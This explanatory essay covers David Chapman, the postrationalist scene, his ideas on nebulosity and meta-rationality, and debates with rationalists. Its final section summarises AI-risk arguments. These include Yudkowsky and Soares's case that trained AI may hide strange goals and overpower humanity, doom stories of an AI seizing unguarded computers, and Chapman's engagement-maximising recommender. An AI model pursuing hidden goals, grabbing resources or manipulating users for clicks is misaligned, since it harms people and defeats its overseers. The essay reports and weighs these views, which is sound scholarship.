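# David Chapman, the postrationalists and AI risk

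## Who the postrationalists are and what Chapman did for them

David Chapman is a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence (AI). His unfinished web book, *Meaningness*, helped shape an online scene known as the postrationalists. Postrationalists hold, roughly, that systematic reasoning is valuable but not enough. Many of them once belonged to the community of self-described rationalists around the website LessWrong, and many now gather in a corner of Twitter that they jokingly call "this part of Twitter", or TPOT. The scene has no membership or agreed doctrine, so two postrationalists may believe different things. Chapman, several other postrationalists and the LessWrong rationalists have all written about the dangers of AI, but they disagree about what the danger is and what to do about it.

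The LessWrong rationalists began as bloggers. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started writing at Overcoming Bias about the ways people deceive themselves, and by 2009 Yudkowsky had moved to LessWrong. He worried most that someone would build a hostile AI capable of wiping out humanity, as Tara Isabella Burton recounts in *Rational Magic* (2023). The Sequences, his long series of essays, became the community's shared reading, and in 2012 members founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley to teach its methods. According to Asterisk's *rat traps*, people on the site wrote miniature treatises on decision theory and competed to explain mathematical theorems clearly. Sarah Perry, an essayist who described the community from outside, noted its atheism, its scientific outlook and its "almost fanatical devotion to Bayes' rule",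 the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Chapman took a first degree in mathematics and a PhD in AI at MIT, and has also studied biochemistry, Old English and Ancient Greek literature. He founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company, and suggests this may be why philosophical theories that require the world to be very unlike the way it looks don't interest him. He is also a Buddhist, "somewhat reluctantly". He and Charlie Awbery lead retreats in tantra, a branch of Buddhism that he describes in *Meaningness Podcast* as concerned with energy and therefore with action.

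He publishes mainly web books, each spread over dozens of web pages and several of them in progress for years. *Meaningness*, the main one, is about purpose, ethics, self and society. *In the Cells of the Eggplant* is about meta-rationality, his word for skill in using formal methods with attention to context and purpose. *Vividness* and *Buddhism for Vampires* are about Buddhism, and *Better without AI* is about how to stop a technology he considers harmful. He also publishes shorter pieces in a newsletter and podcast, which he was still adding to in mid-2026. The slow pace affected how people received him. In Drossbucket's *Metarationality* (2017), a reader recalls that enough of *Meaningness* had appeared only in the previous couple of years for "STEM nerds like me" to start working out what Chapman was talking about.

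### How the scene formed

Nobody is sure who coined the word "postrationality". In 2014 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, drew a map of the rationalist blogs and their neighbours. It included Chapman and several writers connected with Ribbonfarm, a blog run by Venkatesh Rao. Readers of the map began asking what postrationality was, and the blogger Darcey Riley answered with a series of posts. Riley thought Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk had invented the term, but accepted the blame for redefining it to mean this cluster of blogs.

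Gordon Seidoh Worley, a Zen practitioner who was active in the Berkeley rationalist community, gives a different account. He thinks he got his own circle of friends to use the word, which he chose with the passage from modernism to postmodernism in mind. Elsewhere in the same talk he says he regrets coining it. When a reader reminded him of Alexander's map and Riley's posts, Worley conceded that he had forgotten some of this and asked people to treat his history as one data point. The two accounts are consistent if Worley's claim covers only his own group. Riley's 2014 post is better evidence of the word's first use than Worley's memory, recorded years later, though Riley was guessing too.

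Worley's circle started at a Berkeley house party in about 2014 or 2015. He, Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii began talking about Robert Kegan, a Harvard psychologist with a theory of how adults' thinking develops in stages, and Worley and Ashkii were still talking at sunrise. A book club followed, which met every two or three weeks. Its members were bothered that friends who had been through CFAR's training did not seem to be getting better at reaching their goals. They suspected that practice was missing, because a person could reason out a correct theory on paper and still not live by it.

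The reading list reflects that suspicion. It included *The Inner Game of Tennis*, which Worley calls a book about Zen in disguise, and *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's book on improvised theatre, for its chapter on masks and trance. The members read two of Kegan's books, then got the manual for the interview that psychologists use to place a person in Kegan's stages, and practised the interview on one another. They also read *Meaningness*, which was then much rougher, and Worley credits Chapman with bringing together many scattered ideas. An audience member once asked Worley whether he had measured his success. He had not, but he said that his typical day had risen from three or four out of ten to nine, and that a good part of the improvement came from Buddhism.

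Ribbonfarm connected this circle to people who had never been LessWrong rationalists, so the usual account of the scene as a breakaway from LessWrong is incomplete. The blog is older than LessWrong, and its *Full Archive* holds 1,117 posts from 2007 to 2024 by Rao, Perry, Kevin Simler and many others. Worley's *outline of metarationality* traces the ideas to people who immersed themselves in rationality and then ran into its limits. That describes his friends well enough, but not everyone who wrote for Ribbonfarm. It also doesn't describe Chapman, who by Worley's account worked in parallel with Yudkowsky on something different and met the rationalists because he and Yudkowsky were trying to reach similar readers.

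The Berkeley group drifted apart after its members had satisfied their curiosity, and the conversation moved to Twitter. Burton describes a culture of pseudonymous accounts there, some with tens of thousands of followers, along with private group chats and Discord servers. Postrationalists kept meeting old-school rationalists through Twitter's recommendations, and the pandemic moved more of everyone's social life online.

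### How much Chapman mattered

The pseudonymous Twitter figure eigenrobot compiled an annotated syllabus of postrationalism, the fullest account by a participant of what the scene read, while insisting, as a running joke, that postrationalism had never existed. He ranks Perry first among its writers and Chapman second. He singles out Chapman's "A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse", an essay on how technically minded people might move from systematic reasoning to something more flexible. In his judgement, it influenced postrationalist thought more than anything else Chapman wrote, and its vocabulary spread through the scene's conversation. The syllabus also includes two more of Chapman's essays.

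Worley wondered whether the postrationalists would one day have their own Yudkowsky, a single author whose writing reliably changes the people who read it. He said one could perhaps argue that Chapman is that author, but "I don't think it's quite there yet." A commenter on the talk agreed that Chapman is the nearest thing to such a figure, but said Rao had been far more successful at creating an intellectual scene.

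All of this is testimony, mostly from admirers. Worley calls himself a big fan, and eigenrobot presents his list as the perspective of "a single minor postrationalist". No one in this group counted readers or traced who got which idea from whom. Still, people with different favourites put Chapman at or near the top, and the Berkeley book club and Drossbucket's readers separately took up his work in the mid-2010s.

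His Twitter account, @Meaningness, is harder to assess, because the only evidence is a few exchanges that other people preserved. In a LessWrong thread entitled *How can we stop talking past each other when it comes to postrationality?*, one participant links to a tweet of Chapman's as evidence that the "rationality" he criticises is not LessWrong's. Another objects that Chapman has written at length against Bayesianism, the view that degrees of belief should be probabilities, which is Yudkowsky's position. An index of Alexander's posts that mention Chapman includes a tweet that summed up one of Alexander's book reviews as "@slatestarcodex vs. philosophy"; Alexander replied that Chapman and many others had taken him to be attacking philosophy. So Chapman used the account at least to correct readers and argue with other bloggers, but it is unknown how much it helped spread his ideas.

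It is also unclear whether Chapman accepts the label "postrationalist". On his site he calls his subject meta-rationality. Worley considers the two words near-synonyms with different histories and counts Chapman as a fellow creator in the scene. In February 2025 Chapman published a newsletter post titled "A prophesy for postrationalism—or an elegy". Its tagline, in quotation marks, calls postrationalism "a fun and silly scene" that might eventually address the problems of postmodernity. That could describe his own circle or someone else's.

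### Geeks, mops and sociopaths

People have since used one of the essays on eigenrobot's syllabus, Chapman's *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015), to explain what happened to the scene itself. In it, Chapman asks why subcultures stopped being the main creative force in culture around 2000. Part of his answer is that popularity kills them in a predictable sequence. hliyan (2015) posted excerpts from the essay in *Reading* on 31 May 2015.

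A subculture starts with a handful of creators who invent what Chapman calls a New Thing, which might be a musical genre, a religious sect or a political theory. Fanatics gather round them. The fanatics create nothing, but they give money and time, organize events and deal with accountants. Chapman calls both groups geeks, meaning people fascinated by details that bore everyone else. If the New Thing is exciting and people can enjoy it without mastering the details, "mops" (from "member of the public") turn up. Mops want a good time and contribute as little as they reasonably can. The geeks welcome them at first, since an audience is flattering and brings in enough money for some creators to give up their day jobs.

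Then more mops arrive. They prefer the songs that sound most like other popular songs, and some creators oblige them. The fanatics, who signed up to serve fellow enthusiasts, end up serving people who talk about sport and celebrities in the intermission. The fanatics may then all quit, and the subculture collapses.

If the subculture survives, it attracts sociopaths, Chapman's informal term for people who see that the scene has produced coolness, a social network and a paying crowd, and that nobody in it knows how to exploit them. They befriend the creators, imitate them with more polish and become the coolest people in the room. Admission fees go up tenfold, but not much of the money reaches the creators. Within a couple of years the novelty is gone, the product is a diluted "Lite" version, and the sociopaths leave with whatever value remains. Chapman says a creator of genius may instead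 achieve mass appeal and the subculture may reorganise around that person, but this almost never happens without a sociopath's help.

Chapman admits that his remedies are half-hearted. Geeks can put up barriers to entry that keep out mops, which also keeps out sociopaths, because they come only when there are mops to exploit. He puts the best ratio at "maybe" six mops to one geek and says that the fanatics burn out above about ten to one. He gives no data for either figure and doubts that any group could control the ratio. Finally, he borrows Rao's slogan "be slightly evil", meaning that geeks should learn some of the sociopaths' tricks and stop believing that their New Thing is bound to triumph. The whole scheme draws a good deal on Rao, whose "Gervais Principle" sorts the members of any workplace into Clueless, Losers and Sociopaths.

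Worley applies the model to his own scene. He says postrationalism is now fragmented and too big to cohere, partly because mops and sociopaths arrived and diluted it. He also speaks of a "grifter problem", then wonders whether that is ungenerous. But he describes a second process, missing from Chapman's essay, that may explain more. A postrationalist who has mastered formal reasoning and advises people to integrate it with the body sounds, to an outsider, much like someone who dislikes reasoning altogether. People who never learned formal reasoning can therefore use the label to claim they have gone beyond it, even if no one makes money from this. A LessWrong contributor who also lamented the decline added a more cheerful cause, which is that rationalists had absorbed many of the early postrationalist criticisms and left postrationalists with less to criticize.

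The model has had a mixed reception as a general theory. Worley and the LessWrong writer alkjash applied it to the hippies in *On "Geeks, MOPs, and Sociopaths"* (2024) and found that it fits what happened, but so do simpler explanations such as the end of the draft. Alkjash objected that one person can play all three roles at different times, that the names prejudge the matter, and that a scene may just run out of new things to do. Chapman had granted the first point in a footnote, where he calls the categories nebulous. Alexander, in *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, called the essay a classic but said he had rarely seen sociopaths take over anything. In his experience, good people cooperate, then cooperate less, then turn on each other. So many of his commenters reinvented Chapman's model in reply that he conceded he should have shown it more respect.

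A commenter on Worley and alkjash's dialogue applied Chapman's scheme to Chapman himself. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky was the original creator, the postrationalists were people who enjoyed the community without believing its teachings, and Chapman was the imitation guru who came to serve them. Worley answered that Chapman was never really part of the rationalist community. He also denied that postrationalists reject what Yudkowsky teaches, though he admitted that some of their hangers-on do.

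### An outsider's portrait

Burton, who had reported on the rationalists since 2018, wrote about the postrationalists for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of technocracy. Her subjects meditate, read Tarot, take up Vajrayana Buddhism or design rituals. She lists Chapman, Rao and Perry as the scene's leading bloggers and takes from Chapman the idea that meaning is real but not definite. She is sceptical of how her subjects use religion. She argues that they care about what a practice does for them and treat the question of whether it is true as irrelevant or obsolete. She bases this reading on interviews with a small number of people, and another reporter would probably have interpreted such a loose scene differently.

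Burton writes that people left the rationalists because they had come to feel that a focus on measurable goals, such as handing out malaria nets or reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, came at the expense of the parts of life that are harder to quantify. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his years there to a vitamin deficiency. He had been screening potential friends for their usefulness as allies in work on existential risk, and he wanted friendships based on affection. He objected to what the work crowded out, and Burton does not report that he thought the risk was imaginary. She calls Chapman a "foundational postrat writer", but he fits her description awkwardly because he has written a book on the harms of AI and how to stop it.

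## Nebulosity, meta-rationality and stages, and how rationalists replied

Chapman begins with a claim about what the world is like, which he calls nebulosity. He derives from it a view of how people should use formal methods, then borrows a theory from psychology to explain why some people find that view natural and others can't make sense of it. Rationalists have objected to all of this, sometimes on the merits and sometimes because they thought his description didn't fit them.

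### Nebulosity and pattern

"Nebulosity" means being like a cloud. In *Clouds and fields*, a page of *Meaningness*, Chapman points out that a cloud can look solid from a distance and turn out to be thin fog when you walk into it. Clouds often have no clear edge. Nobody can say exactly how many are in a stretch of sky, and there is no exact moment when an evaporating cloud stops existing. Chapman thinks meanings are nebulous in the same way. A piece of music can be highly meaningful even though no listener can say which bit means what, and some songs that mattered enormously to him at fifteen now seem quite meaningless.

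Most people would agree that such things are hard to know, but Chapman goes further and says that often there is no hidden answer to find. He therefore considers nebulosity ontological (about what exists) rather than epistemological (about what anyone knows). In his account, nebulosity is inseparable from pattern, the reliable and distinct side of things that lets people use words and follow tunes. He thinks people go wrong by denying either one. Eternalism is his name for treating meanings as fixed and certain, and nihilism is the conclusion that there are no meanings because they aren't fixed.

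Chapman declines to define nebulosity precisely, and apologises for this, saying that a rigorous definition is possible but would be highly technical. Without one, it is hard to tell how much he is claiming. A physicist could in principle list the density of water droplets at every point in the sky, and a critic might then say that only the word "cloud" is vague. Chapman's answer, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, is that no better word would help, because the world has no sharp line where we want one. That is a good reason to stop looking for a perfect definition, but a weaker reason to say that the vagueness would exist if nobody cared where clouds end.

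Chapman also holds that meaning is neither objective nor subjective. He compares it to a rainbow, which needs sunlight, water droplets and an observer. Worley defended the idea to the LessWrong user SpectrumDT in *What is "Meaningness"*, reading it as "not only subjective". He said that even a taste for sugar has causes outside a person's control. SpectrumDT asked what would then count as purely subjective, and Worley answered that nothing would. On Worley's reading, the claim is probably true but does little to distinguish the meaning of a life from a taste for sugar.

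### Water in the refrigerator

If the world is nebulous, no set of rules can fit it exactly. In *What they don't teach you at STEM school*, a post from November 2016, Chapman defines a system as, roughly, a collection of concepts and rules that someone could print in a book weighing less than ten kilograms and follow consciously. He uses "rationality" to mean good thinking inside such systems, and "rationalism" to mean the belief that some system gives a complete guide to correct thought. Meta-rationality, according to his introduction to *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, covers evaluating, selecting, combining, modifying and creating systems. He counts using one system to reason about another as ordinary systematic thinking rather than meta-rationality.

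The book's title comes from an exchange that Chapman discusses in *Purpose of meaning*. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a second person says yes. The first looks, can't see any and asks where it is. The second says it is in the cells of the eggplant. Chapman's answer to whether the "yes" was true is "It depends", and he adds that this is the wrong question anyway.

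If water is defined as a chemical, the answer "yes" is correct but useless to a thirsty person. Defining it as drinkable liquid in a container suits the thirsty person but misleads anyone who needs the inside of the refrigerator to be completely dry. Chapman says in *Clouds and eggplants* that what counts as water depends on what you want it for. The meta-rational step is to find out why the person is asking and then choose the definition. People take this step so easily at home that they don't notice it, but Chapman thinks they often omit it in technical work, where the method comes with a definition already chosen.

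A LessWrong commenter objected that the question is merely ambiguous. Chapman's answer, in Matuschak's summary, uses a different question about eggplants, which is whether they are fruits. They are fruits in botany but not in cooking, and adding the word "botanically" doesn't fully settle the question. A botanist's definition refers to a part of a flowering plant, so someone still has to decide whether an eggplant is part of the plant after a farmer has cut it off. Each such case is easy to settle when it comes up, but there are always more, and no one can settle them all in advance.

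This is persuasive about everyday language, but it is less clear how much it offers science, where Chapman most wants to apply it. He would like to end his proposed curriculum with legendary feats of meta-rationality, but he admits that none of the many he has in mind come from science or engineering. He suspects that meta-rational insights lie behind many breakthroughs and that journal articles leave out the thinking. He may be right, but that omission would also make his claim difficult to check.

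### Stages 3, 4 and 5

Chapman uses Kegan's theory to explain who can take the meta-rational step. In Kegan's scheme, a person at any stage is "subject" to something, meaning it makes up who they are and they can't step back from it. At the next stage, it becomes an "object" that they have and can examine. Chapman's main account of the theory is *Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence*.

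At stage 3, relationships make up the self. People at this stage are good at feeling what others feel, but when two people want incompatible things from them, they tend to give in to whoever shows the stronger emotion. At stage 4, people have relationships rather than being made up of them, and organise them by principles and commitments they have chosen. Chapman illustrates the difference with an example from Kegan, in which a married couple has planned a week away without the children. One spouse visits their parents, who complain that they hardly ever see the grandchildren. The stage 3 solution is to invite the grandparents on the trip and bring the children too, so that everyone will be happy. Someone at stage 4 sees that a marriage has different needs from an extended family and that the promise to the spouse came first, so they would at least talk to the spouse before inviting anyone.

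At stage 5, the systems become objects. A person has several, none of them entirely coherent, and uses each where it works. Chapman says he changed Kegan's account of this stage slightly, partly because of his understanding of Vajrayana Buddhism.

People moving from stage 4 to stage 5 go through a difficult period that Chapman calls stage 4.5. They have watched one system after another fail and have realised that no principle is ultimate. They conclude that nothing means anything, and some get stuck. He also insists that nobody can jump from stage 3 to stage 5, because people can't stand outside systems they never learned to use.

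Chapman draws a warning about society from this in "A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse", which the P2P Foundation excerpted at length as *Post-Modernism Has Destroyed the Bridge to Rationality*. He argues that the early postmodern thinkers had mastered systematic reasoning before they criticised it, and that their criticism was largely correct. Universities then taught the criticism to students who had not yet learned to reason systematically, and who come away believing that every system is a tool of oppression. Some of them go on to run governments, companies and charities, which need people who understand impersonal rules and procedures. If these institutions collapse before anyone has built a replacement, Chapman writes, "everyone will die", though he adds that he doesn't mean to be alarmist. His remedy is to show people that stage 5 exists, so that they can accept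 stage 4 as a step on the way without having to believe it is the whole truth.

### How good the evidence for stages is

Chapman gives rough figures from Kegan's *In Over Our Heads* for American adults in the late 1980s or early 1990s. About a third were at stage 3, with a few below it. Another third were between stages 3 and 4, a third were consistently at stage 4, and about 5% had gone further. Ignelzi (2021), in *Meaning Making*, likewise reports that research puts most adults at or between stages 3 and 4. Chapman suspects that the proportions have changed, because postmodern criticism has made stage 4 harder to reach and easier to leave. His fear of collapse rests on this trend, but he says he has no numbers for it.

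The figures are only as reliable as the subject-object interview, in which raters judge what a person can and can't step back from. Two acquaintances paid Sarah Constantin to review the research. In *Are adult developmental stages real?*, Constantin (2017) found one study of cadets at the West Point military academy in which raters agreed 63% of the time. She doesn't say how fine a distinction they had to agree on, but 63% is poor if they only had to name a whole stage. The cadets moved from stage 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 during their years there, and in the final year their stage correlated at 0.41 with their grades for military development. In a study of 67 executives, those at higher stages tended to be older and to perform better as leaders.

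So the interview measures something that matters at work, but Chapman's argument also needs the stages to come in a fixed order. Constantin found no study of whether people skip Kegan's stages or slip back to earlier ones. The best support for a fixed order comes from Lawrence Kohlberg's related stages of moral reasoning, which children seem to pass through in sequence. But Kohlberg measured how people talk about moral dilemmas, which may differ from how they act. Chapman also says that a person's thinking, ethics and relationships advance together. Jean Piaget, whose work on children Kegan built on, expected similar leaps across all of a child's skills, but researchers never found them.

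Constantin had earlier looked at other research that bears indirectly on the question. In *Does it make sense to talk about "rational people"?* (2014), she asked whether some people consistently avoid the standard errors of judgement, and found that a sizeable minority do. On a three-question test where the intuitive answers are wrong, 17% of college students and 45% of MIT students answered every question correctly. But more intelligent people were better at avoiding only some errors, mostly those that following formal rules can prevent. They were just as likely to favour their own side or cling to a first estimate, and avoiding those errors depends more on a willingness to question one's own beliefs. This partly supports Chapman, because it suggests that someone can be excellent at working within a system and no better than average at doubting it. It doesn't show that the ability to doubt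 a system is a later stage, or that people can acquire it only after learning to work within one.

Chapman has become more careful about stage 5 than some of his readers. In *Stage five is nothing special*, a short audio talk, he says that there are fewer realistic studies of it than he would like, and that he relies significantly on personal experience and "anecdata". He is also uncomfortable with people who treat it as a kind of sainthood. Yet in *Natural misunderstandings of adult stage theory* he writes that people increasingly recognise the ability as "a superpower", so his own writing may have encouraged such people. He had already warned in the bridge essay that the theory is a conceptual model, "not Eternal Truth", in a passage that a blogger quoted in *A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse* (2018).

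At least one prominent rationalist has accepted Kegan's theory as a model. Alexander wrote in *What Developmental Milestones Are You Missing?* (2015) that developmental psychology had never helped him understand his friends or himself, and that Chapman's summary of Kegan had changed his mind.

### The dispute over Bayesianism

The sharpest exchanges came earlier, in 2013, over probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

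P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Chapman has no objection to Bayes' rule and thinks schools should teach probability. In a post on *Meaningness*, he complained that "pop Bayesians" revere the rule but hardly ever use it. After watching a video by Julia Galef, a prominent advocate, he concluded that its message came down to being less sure of your beliefs. That is good advice, but it doesn't need a theorem. He worried that the mathematics might instead give people a reason to feel certain. His evidence was only his impression that the Bayesians he met online often seemed confident of things he found very unlikely. He gave Bayesianism two out of ten on a joke scale of dangerous ideas.

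Alexander replied on his blog in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*. He argued that Bayesianism is a real theory of knowledge that looks like common sense only to people who have already absorbed it. He said it avoids the extremes of two other theories: one treats every statement as proved or not proved, and the other, which he associated with the writer Robert Anton Wilson, recommends believing nothing. Alexander recalled a discussion in medical school about whether to commit a patient who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. A fellow student said that any chance of suicide was enough. Alexander pointed out that there was some chance the student would commit suicide too. The student laughed, and a senior psychiatrist had to explain probability. Alexander's point was that people manage uncertainty well enough in familiar situations but need a theory in unfamiliar ones.

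Chapman answered in the comments that Bayesianism isn't wrong, only "extremely limited" as an account of good thinking. He said that whenever he pointed out the limits, people told him that "Bayesian" just meant paying attention to evidence, and that a word that meant so little couldn't be usefully argued about. Vaniver, another commenter, defined a Bayesian more precisely as someone who puts numbers on their uncertainty, makes decisions by expected value and regards uncertainty as a fact about their own mind, not about the world. Chapman asked how often Vaniver actually did the calculations. Chapman did them very occasionally himself, and said he would like to know a way to do them every day.

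Chapman also made a more technical charge, that LessWrong lumps together several kinds of uncertainty. His list, which he said was off the top of his head, included chaotic systems, things no one can observe, processes that change over time, measurement error, mistakes in the model and the limits of the thinker's own brain. A LessWrong commenter replied item by item, saying that weather forecasters handle chaos with statistics, that standard methods exist for missing data and time series, and that measurement error is arguably where modern statistics began. For mistakes in the model, the commenter said, statisticians can average over several models.

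That last answer ran into trouble because Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses that someone has listed. Suppose a doctor considers influenza at 0.7 and a cold at 0.3. Test results will shift those numbers, but they will always add up to 1, even if the patient has malaria. Malaria started at zero, and each update multiplies by that zero. A second commenter noted that for this reason Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician, checks his models with methods he doesn't regard as Bayesian. The defenders replied that the fault is in having too short a list, and that an ideal reasoner would list everything, though they conceded that no one can do this in practice. This is close to what Chapman was saying, but he thinks the skill of noticing that the list is wrong deserves study in its own right, while his opponents see it as a rough approximation to the ideal.

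He later made a stronger argument. In Matuschak's notes on the *Eggplant* book, the main example is the statement "Alain is bald", said of a man with a few fine hairs near his ears. Nobody is uncertain about Alain's head, so it makes no sense to say that he is bald with probability 0.73. Counting the hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald, because that depends on why you are asking. A Bayesian can still estimate the chance that a particular barber would call Alain bald, but someone has to choose that question first, because the formula doesn't determine it. Nothing on the 2013 list was quite like this, so the item-by-item reply doesn't address it.

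Alexander and Chapman also disagreed about where research should go, in a comment exchange that Drossbucket quotes. Alexander observed that people can judge by eye where a projectile will land, often faster than they could calculate it. He argued that physics was still worth inventing, and that a mathematical theory of thinking might gradually take over from intuition in a similar way. Chapman replied that he would love to have a tidy system for how to think, but that he strongly believes there isn't one, and that looking for one distracts people from collecting untidy methods that work.

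### Whether LessWrong is the target

Many rationalists think Chapman is arguing with someone else. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong, said in a public talk that his critique isn't aimed at their kind of rationality, and the thread *How can we stop talking past each other* began as a response to them. One commenter there said that 95% of Chapman's criticism has nothing to do with the site. The commenter said that Chapman means the much older philosophical tradition, and that Yudkowsky had made most of the same complaints about "old Rationality" in the Sequences. Another comment listed topics that the Sequences share with Chapman's case against Bayesianism, including the fact that a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, and uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

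The percentages are rhetorical, but the overlap is real, if incomplete. Chapman's 2013 post names LessWrong as the main pop Bayesian website and disputes a definition he found there. He accepted most of it but objected to the claim that people "must" apply the laws of probability if they want correct beliefs. The *Eggplant* book is mostly about the older tradition, but the posts on Bayesianism were about LessWrong. Worley identifies a further disagreement in his *Outline of metarationality*. He says that postrationalists don't privilege truth, and that other criteria sometimes work better for making sense of the world. Few LessWrong rationalists would accept that.

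They also dislike the ranking. A LessWrong commenter called Viliam, whom Drossbucket quotes, wrote that the "post-" in "postrational" is just a claim to be smarter. He saw many useful tools in the Sequences but only one idea in the talk of Kegan stages. Drossbucket, who likes Chapman's work, agrees that telling critics they haven't reached a high enough stage is "obnoxious". Chapman writes that people at stage 3 tend to mistake stage 4 for plain selfishness. That may be true, but a believer in the theory can explain away almost any objection with a remark like that. Someone in the LessWrong thread claimed to have reached level 6, so high that Kegan himself didn't know about it. A more patient critic asked, in *Do "adult developmental stages" theories have any pre-theoretic motivation?*, why anyone should assume that such differences between people have a better and a worse end. People also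 differ in how much they fidget, for example, but no one treats those differences as stages.

Rationalists answer the charge of rigidity by saying that rationality is whatever wins, so a good rationalist will switch to any method that beats Bayesian reasoning. Postrationalists reply that rationalists say this but never do it. Viliam, though a critic, described the difference fairly. In his account, rationalists keep improving one map of the world, trusting that it will come to match the territory. Postrationalists doubt that any single map will get there in a lifetime, partly because the map shapes how its owner interprets new information, so they keep several and switch between them. No one in these exchanges counted how often members of either group actually change their methods. The closest evidence is Pace's own history. He recalled that he once reasoned within one framework and couldn't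 really engage with other schools of thought, but later learned to. The thread's author took this as a move from stage 4 to stage 5, but it could just as well describe a rationalist who got better at rationality.

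## What rationalists, Chapman and other postrationalists say about AI risk

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly because he wanted readers who could follow his argument about hostile AI. The most recent full version of that argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) using methods like today's, everyone will die.

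### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say AIs are grown rather than crafted. To make a modern system, engineers set up a network of billions of adjustable numbers, then run a procedure that repeatedly nudges each number in whichever direction improves the output. The result may hold a conversation or write software, but nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, and nobody can look at the numbers and explain why it does what it does.

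They then argue that training a system to succeed at hard problems will make it behave as if it wanted things. Solving hard problems takes persistence and finding ways around obstacles, so training strengthens those habits. The argument doesn't depend on whether the machine feels anything. A chess program, for example, defends its queen without having feelings about it.

Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, and engineers can only select for the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar, which supplied energy. Humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could not have predicted that. In the same way, they think, an AI that looks helpful in training could turn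 out to prefer something strange once it has more options.

A superintelligence with strange preferences could have reasons to harm people without hating them. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, and people are using some of both. People might also build a second superintelligence that competes with the first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, just as you can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to predict their moves. Their story about an AI called Sable illustrates one way this could happen, but the argument doesn't depend on its details.

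Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers would get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it. Tests on a weaker system can't show that a stronger one is safe, because a system that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can. The two therefore want an international treaty to stop the work.

Many rationalists and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) put the odds of catastrophe far lower. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, criticised the comparison with evolution in a 2025 review. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many situations and change its training when they dislike the result. An AI whose goals are slightly off might also be far from lethal. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, training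 must miss its target by enough to kill everyone, which is harder to establish than that it misses at all.

### Chapman's case: fear power

Chapman also wants to stop AI, but his argument doesn't require a superintelligence. *Better without AI*, which appeared free on the web in early 2023 and in paperback that December, is mainly about what he calls moderate, or medium-sized, apocalypses, by which he means disasters up to the scale of the worst wars and oppressions in history. In his introduction he places them between the concerns of two existing fields. AI ethics deals mostly with unfair treatment of individuals by the systems that governments and companies already use, while AI safety deals with human extinction. He takes both concerns seriously, but thinks the dangers between them are worse than the unfair treatment and more likely than extinction.

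Chapman's main claim is that people should fear power rather than intelligence. A crude machine in control of something important may be a more serious threat than a brilliant one that can't act on the world. Matt Arnold's chapter notes for his audiobook recording of the book, collected on Metacast's *Fluidity*, summarize Chapman's position as being that superintelligence should scare us "only insofar as it grants superpowers". Chapman therefore looks for large, unguarded pools of power, such as databases of personal information and badly secured computers, which the AI breaks into at the start of many AI doom stories. Such pools are dangerous whether the user is an AI, a government or a criminal, so reducing them is worthwhile even if no one ever builds a superintelligence.

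Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would make its own power, perhaps by inventing weapons or manufacturing methods that no one had thought to guard. Chapman considers a story like this, in which an AI rapidly improves itself and then kills everyone with microscopic machines. He agrees that nobody could prevent this, but he thinks the story depends on too many leaps, such as the AI solving difficult physics in seconds. The safety gained by guarding existing pools of power therefore depends on how much a very intelligent system could do with very little.

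Chapman also thinks most people picture the wrong kind of machine, an autonomous agent with its own goals, which he calls mind-like AI. Sceptics often dismiss the danger by saying that machines can't have real goals. He replies that agency is nebulous, and that removing "real" agency from a disaster story doesn't seem to make the disaster less likely. One of his examples is a video of white blood cells, which look as if they are hunting. He thinks people who do believe in the danger make a related mistake when they watch only for something that acts like a person and overlook systems that do harm in less familiar ways.

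Chapman also finds the theories of motivation in this literature simplistic, and says that their authors confuse them with theories of ethics. He criticizes, among others, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He believes that systems built on such ideas would be monsters. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a detailed theory of motivation to make their case, only the claim that successful systems push hard toward some outcome. Chapman accepts that systems without minds can do that.

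### The Mooglebook scenario

Chapman's main example of such a system belongs to a company he calls Mooglebook, blending the names of real technology giants. Its AI is a recommender, software that selects the posts, videos and advertisements each user sees next. It has no plan and no understanding of politics. Engineers set it to maximise clicks on advertisements, which people can click only if they keep looking at the screen.

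The recommender tries different material on an enormous number of users and shows more of whatever holds their attention. Anger at another group holds it very well. People who make videos and write posts notice what gets an audience and produce more of it, for the attention or for a share of the advertising money, so they end up working for the system without being told to. Some of what they produce becomes what Chapman calls artificial ideologies, sets of beliefs that spread because the recommender promotes them. Nobody designed these ideologies, and people can hold them without ever having thought them through.

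Institutions such as newspapers, universities and political parties need the same audience, so they adapt to it next. Chapman predicts that governments will take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, and that companies will stop understanding their own strategies. People may respond with helplessness, or they may revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to stay alive. In the chapter notes, he calls the decay of critical institutions "not just likely, but well under way".

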